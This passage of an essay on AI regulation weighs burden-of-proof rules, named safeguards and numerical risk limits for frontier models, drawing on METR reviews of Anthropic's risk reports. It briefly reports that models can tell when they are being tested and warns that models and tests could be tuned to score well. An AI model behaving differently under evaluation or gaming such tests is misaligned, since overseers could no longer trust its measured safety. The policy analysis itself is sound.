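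METR raised related problems in earlier reviews. In March, it warned that alignment tests may be less informative because models can tell when someone is testing them (METR, 2026). In May, it concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for the risk from models that automate AI research (METR, 2026).

Capability thresholds did not remove the uncertainty either. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating research. By then, models had reached the top of the range that the company's best task-based tests could measure, so those tests could no longer show how far the models' abilities extended beyond it.

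### Making the developer prove it

When p is unknown, the law can put the burden of proof on the developer, as Britain does with ALARP. In the example, the developer would have to spend the $5 million on the safeguard unless it could show that p was below 1 in 1,400, which it could not. That is a good result when the safeguard is cheap and the possible loss is 1,000 lives.

But if the penalty for failing is a ban on release, a rule requiring proof that p is below 1 in 100,000 would stop every frontier model, including safe and useful ones, because no developer could now prove it. Some people want such a halt, but legislators should decide on it openly rather than adopt it through a rule of evidence. The burden of proof works best when the developer can meet it by adding a reasonable precaution.

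Another objection is that the developer would produce most of the evidence itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on much better access than the October review, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was trying to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. A judge can read such evidence in private, so secrecy is less of a problem in court than in public debate. But METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a judge would probably find it at least as hard to interpret.

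Cotra thinks current safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify. She proposes that companies and outside investigators publish far more of the underlying evidence, so that other scientists can check their conclusions. This would help, but it could not make developers reveal weaknesses that attackers might exploit.

The proof would also have to continue after release. METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than a separate assessment of each model at release. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, so the yearly risk p in the example can begin before the first sale.

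### Requiring named safeguards

Legislators could instead require the $5 million safeguard by name, whatever the value of p. A regulator could check whether the review team existed, much as the CPSC can time how long a mower blade takes to stop. If the optimistic expert was right, the rule would waste $4.3 million a year, a small loss for a company that spends billions on computing.

But the regulator would need to know that the safeguard halves p, and that reduction is as hard to measure as p itself. A filter that stops half of all dangerous requests does not necessarily stop half of all attackers, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 50 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who tries five times has about a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

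A safeguard can also be in place but not work. According to the blog post on the August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material. The disclosure led it to raise its risk rating for known biological and chemical weapons. Under a rule that required only "a classifier", the company might have counted as compliant throughout. The law would have to require regular testing of the safeguard and prompt reports of any failure.

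Koessler and colleagues worry that detailed rules could lock in safety measures that soon become outdated. This is a serious concern for AI, where a new kind of attack can defeat a filter within weeks. The regulator could revise its list of safeguards often, but under American law each revision might require new findings and have to survive a new lawsuit. Developers would also have little reason to invent better safeguards if the law gave them credit only for those on the list.

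### Setting a number and a method

The most ambitious fix is to set a numerical limit on p and prescribe how to estimate it. The law might set the limit at 1 in 100,000 for a disaster that kills 1,000 people, list the scenarios to include, specify the baseline and require independent assessors for each step. Two developers with the same evidence should then get similar answers.

The method would need precise boundaries. American launch regulators once had separate risk limits for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast, each set at 30 in a million, but later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. An AI rule would similarly have to specify whether 1 in 100,000 covered one kind of attack or all of them. It would also have to specify when the harm counts, because building a biological weapon may take several years, so the deaths could fall outside a one-year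 estimate.

Supporters can point out that a prescribed estimate can be useful without being a perfect forecast. EPA's hypothetical neighbor is unrealistic, but using the same one everywhere lets the agency compare factories. A standard AI estimate could similarly help a regulator rank models and find the weakest safeguards, even if the final number was wrong.

The EPA can measure a factory's emissions and has evidence about how chemicals affect people, but lawmakers have no accepted method of estimating loss-of-control risk to write into law. A method chosen too early could miss the most important danger, and companies would adjust their models and tests to score well. Officials would also need enough expertise to check each estimate and, according to Koessler and colleagues, might have to produce their own.

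If the true range of risk runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a developer that reports a risk of 1 in 120,000 has not shown that its model is safer than one with a reported risk of 1 in 80,000. A hard limit of 1 in 100,000 would still allow the first model and ban the second. Until the estimates improve, a regulator would do better to use the number to decide which safeguards to require, as the NRC does with its safety goals.
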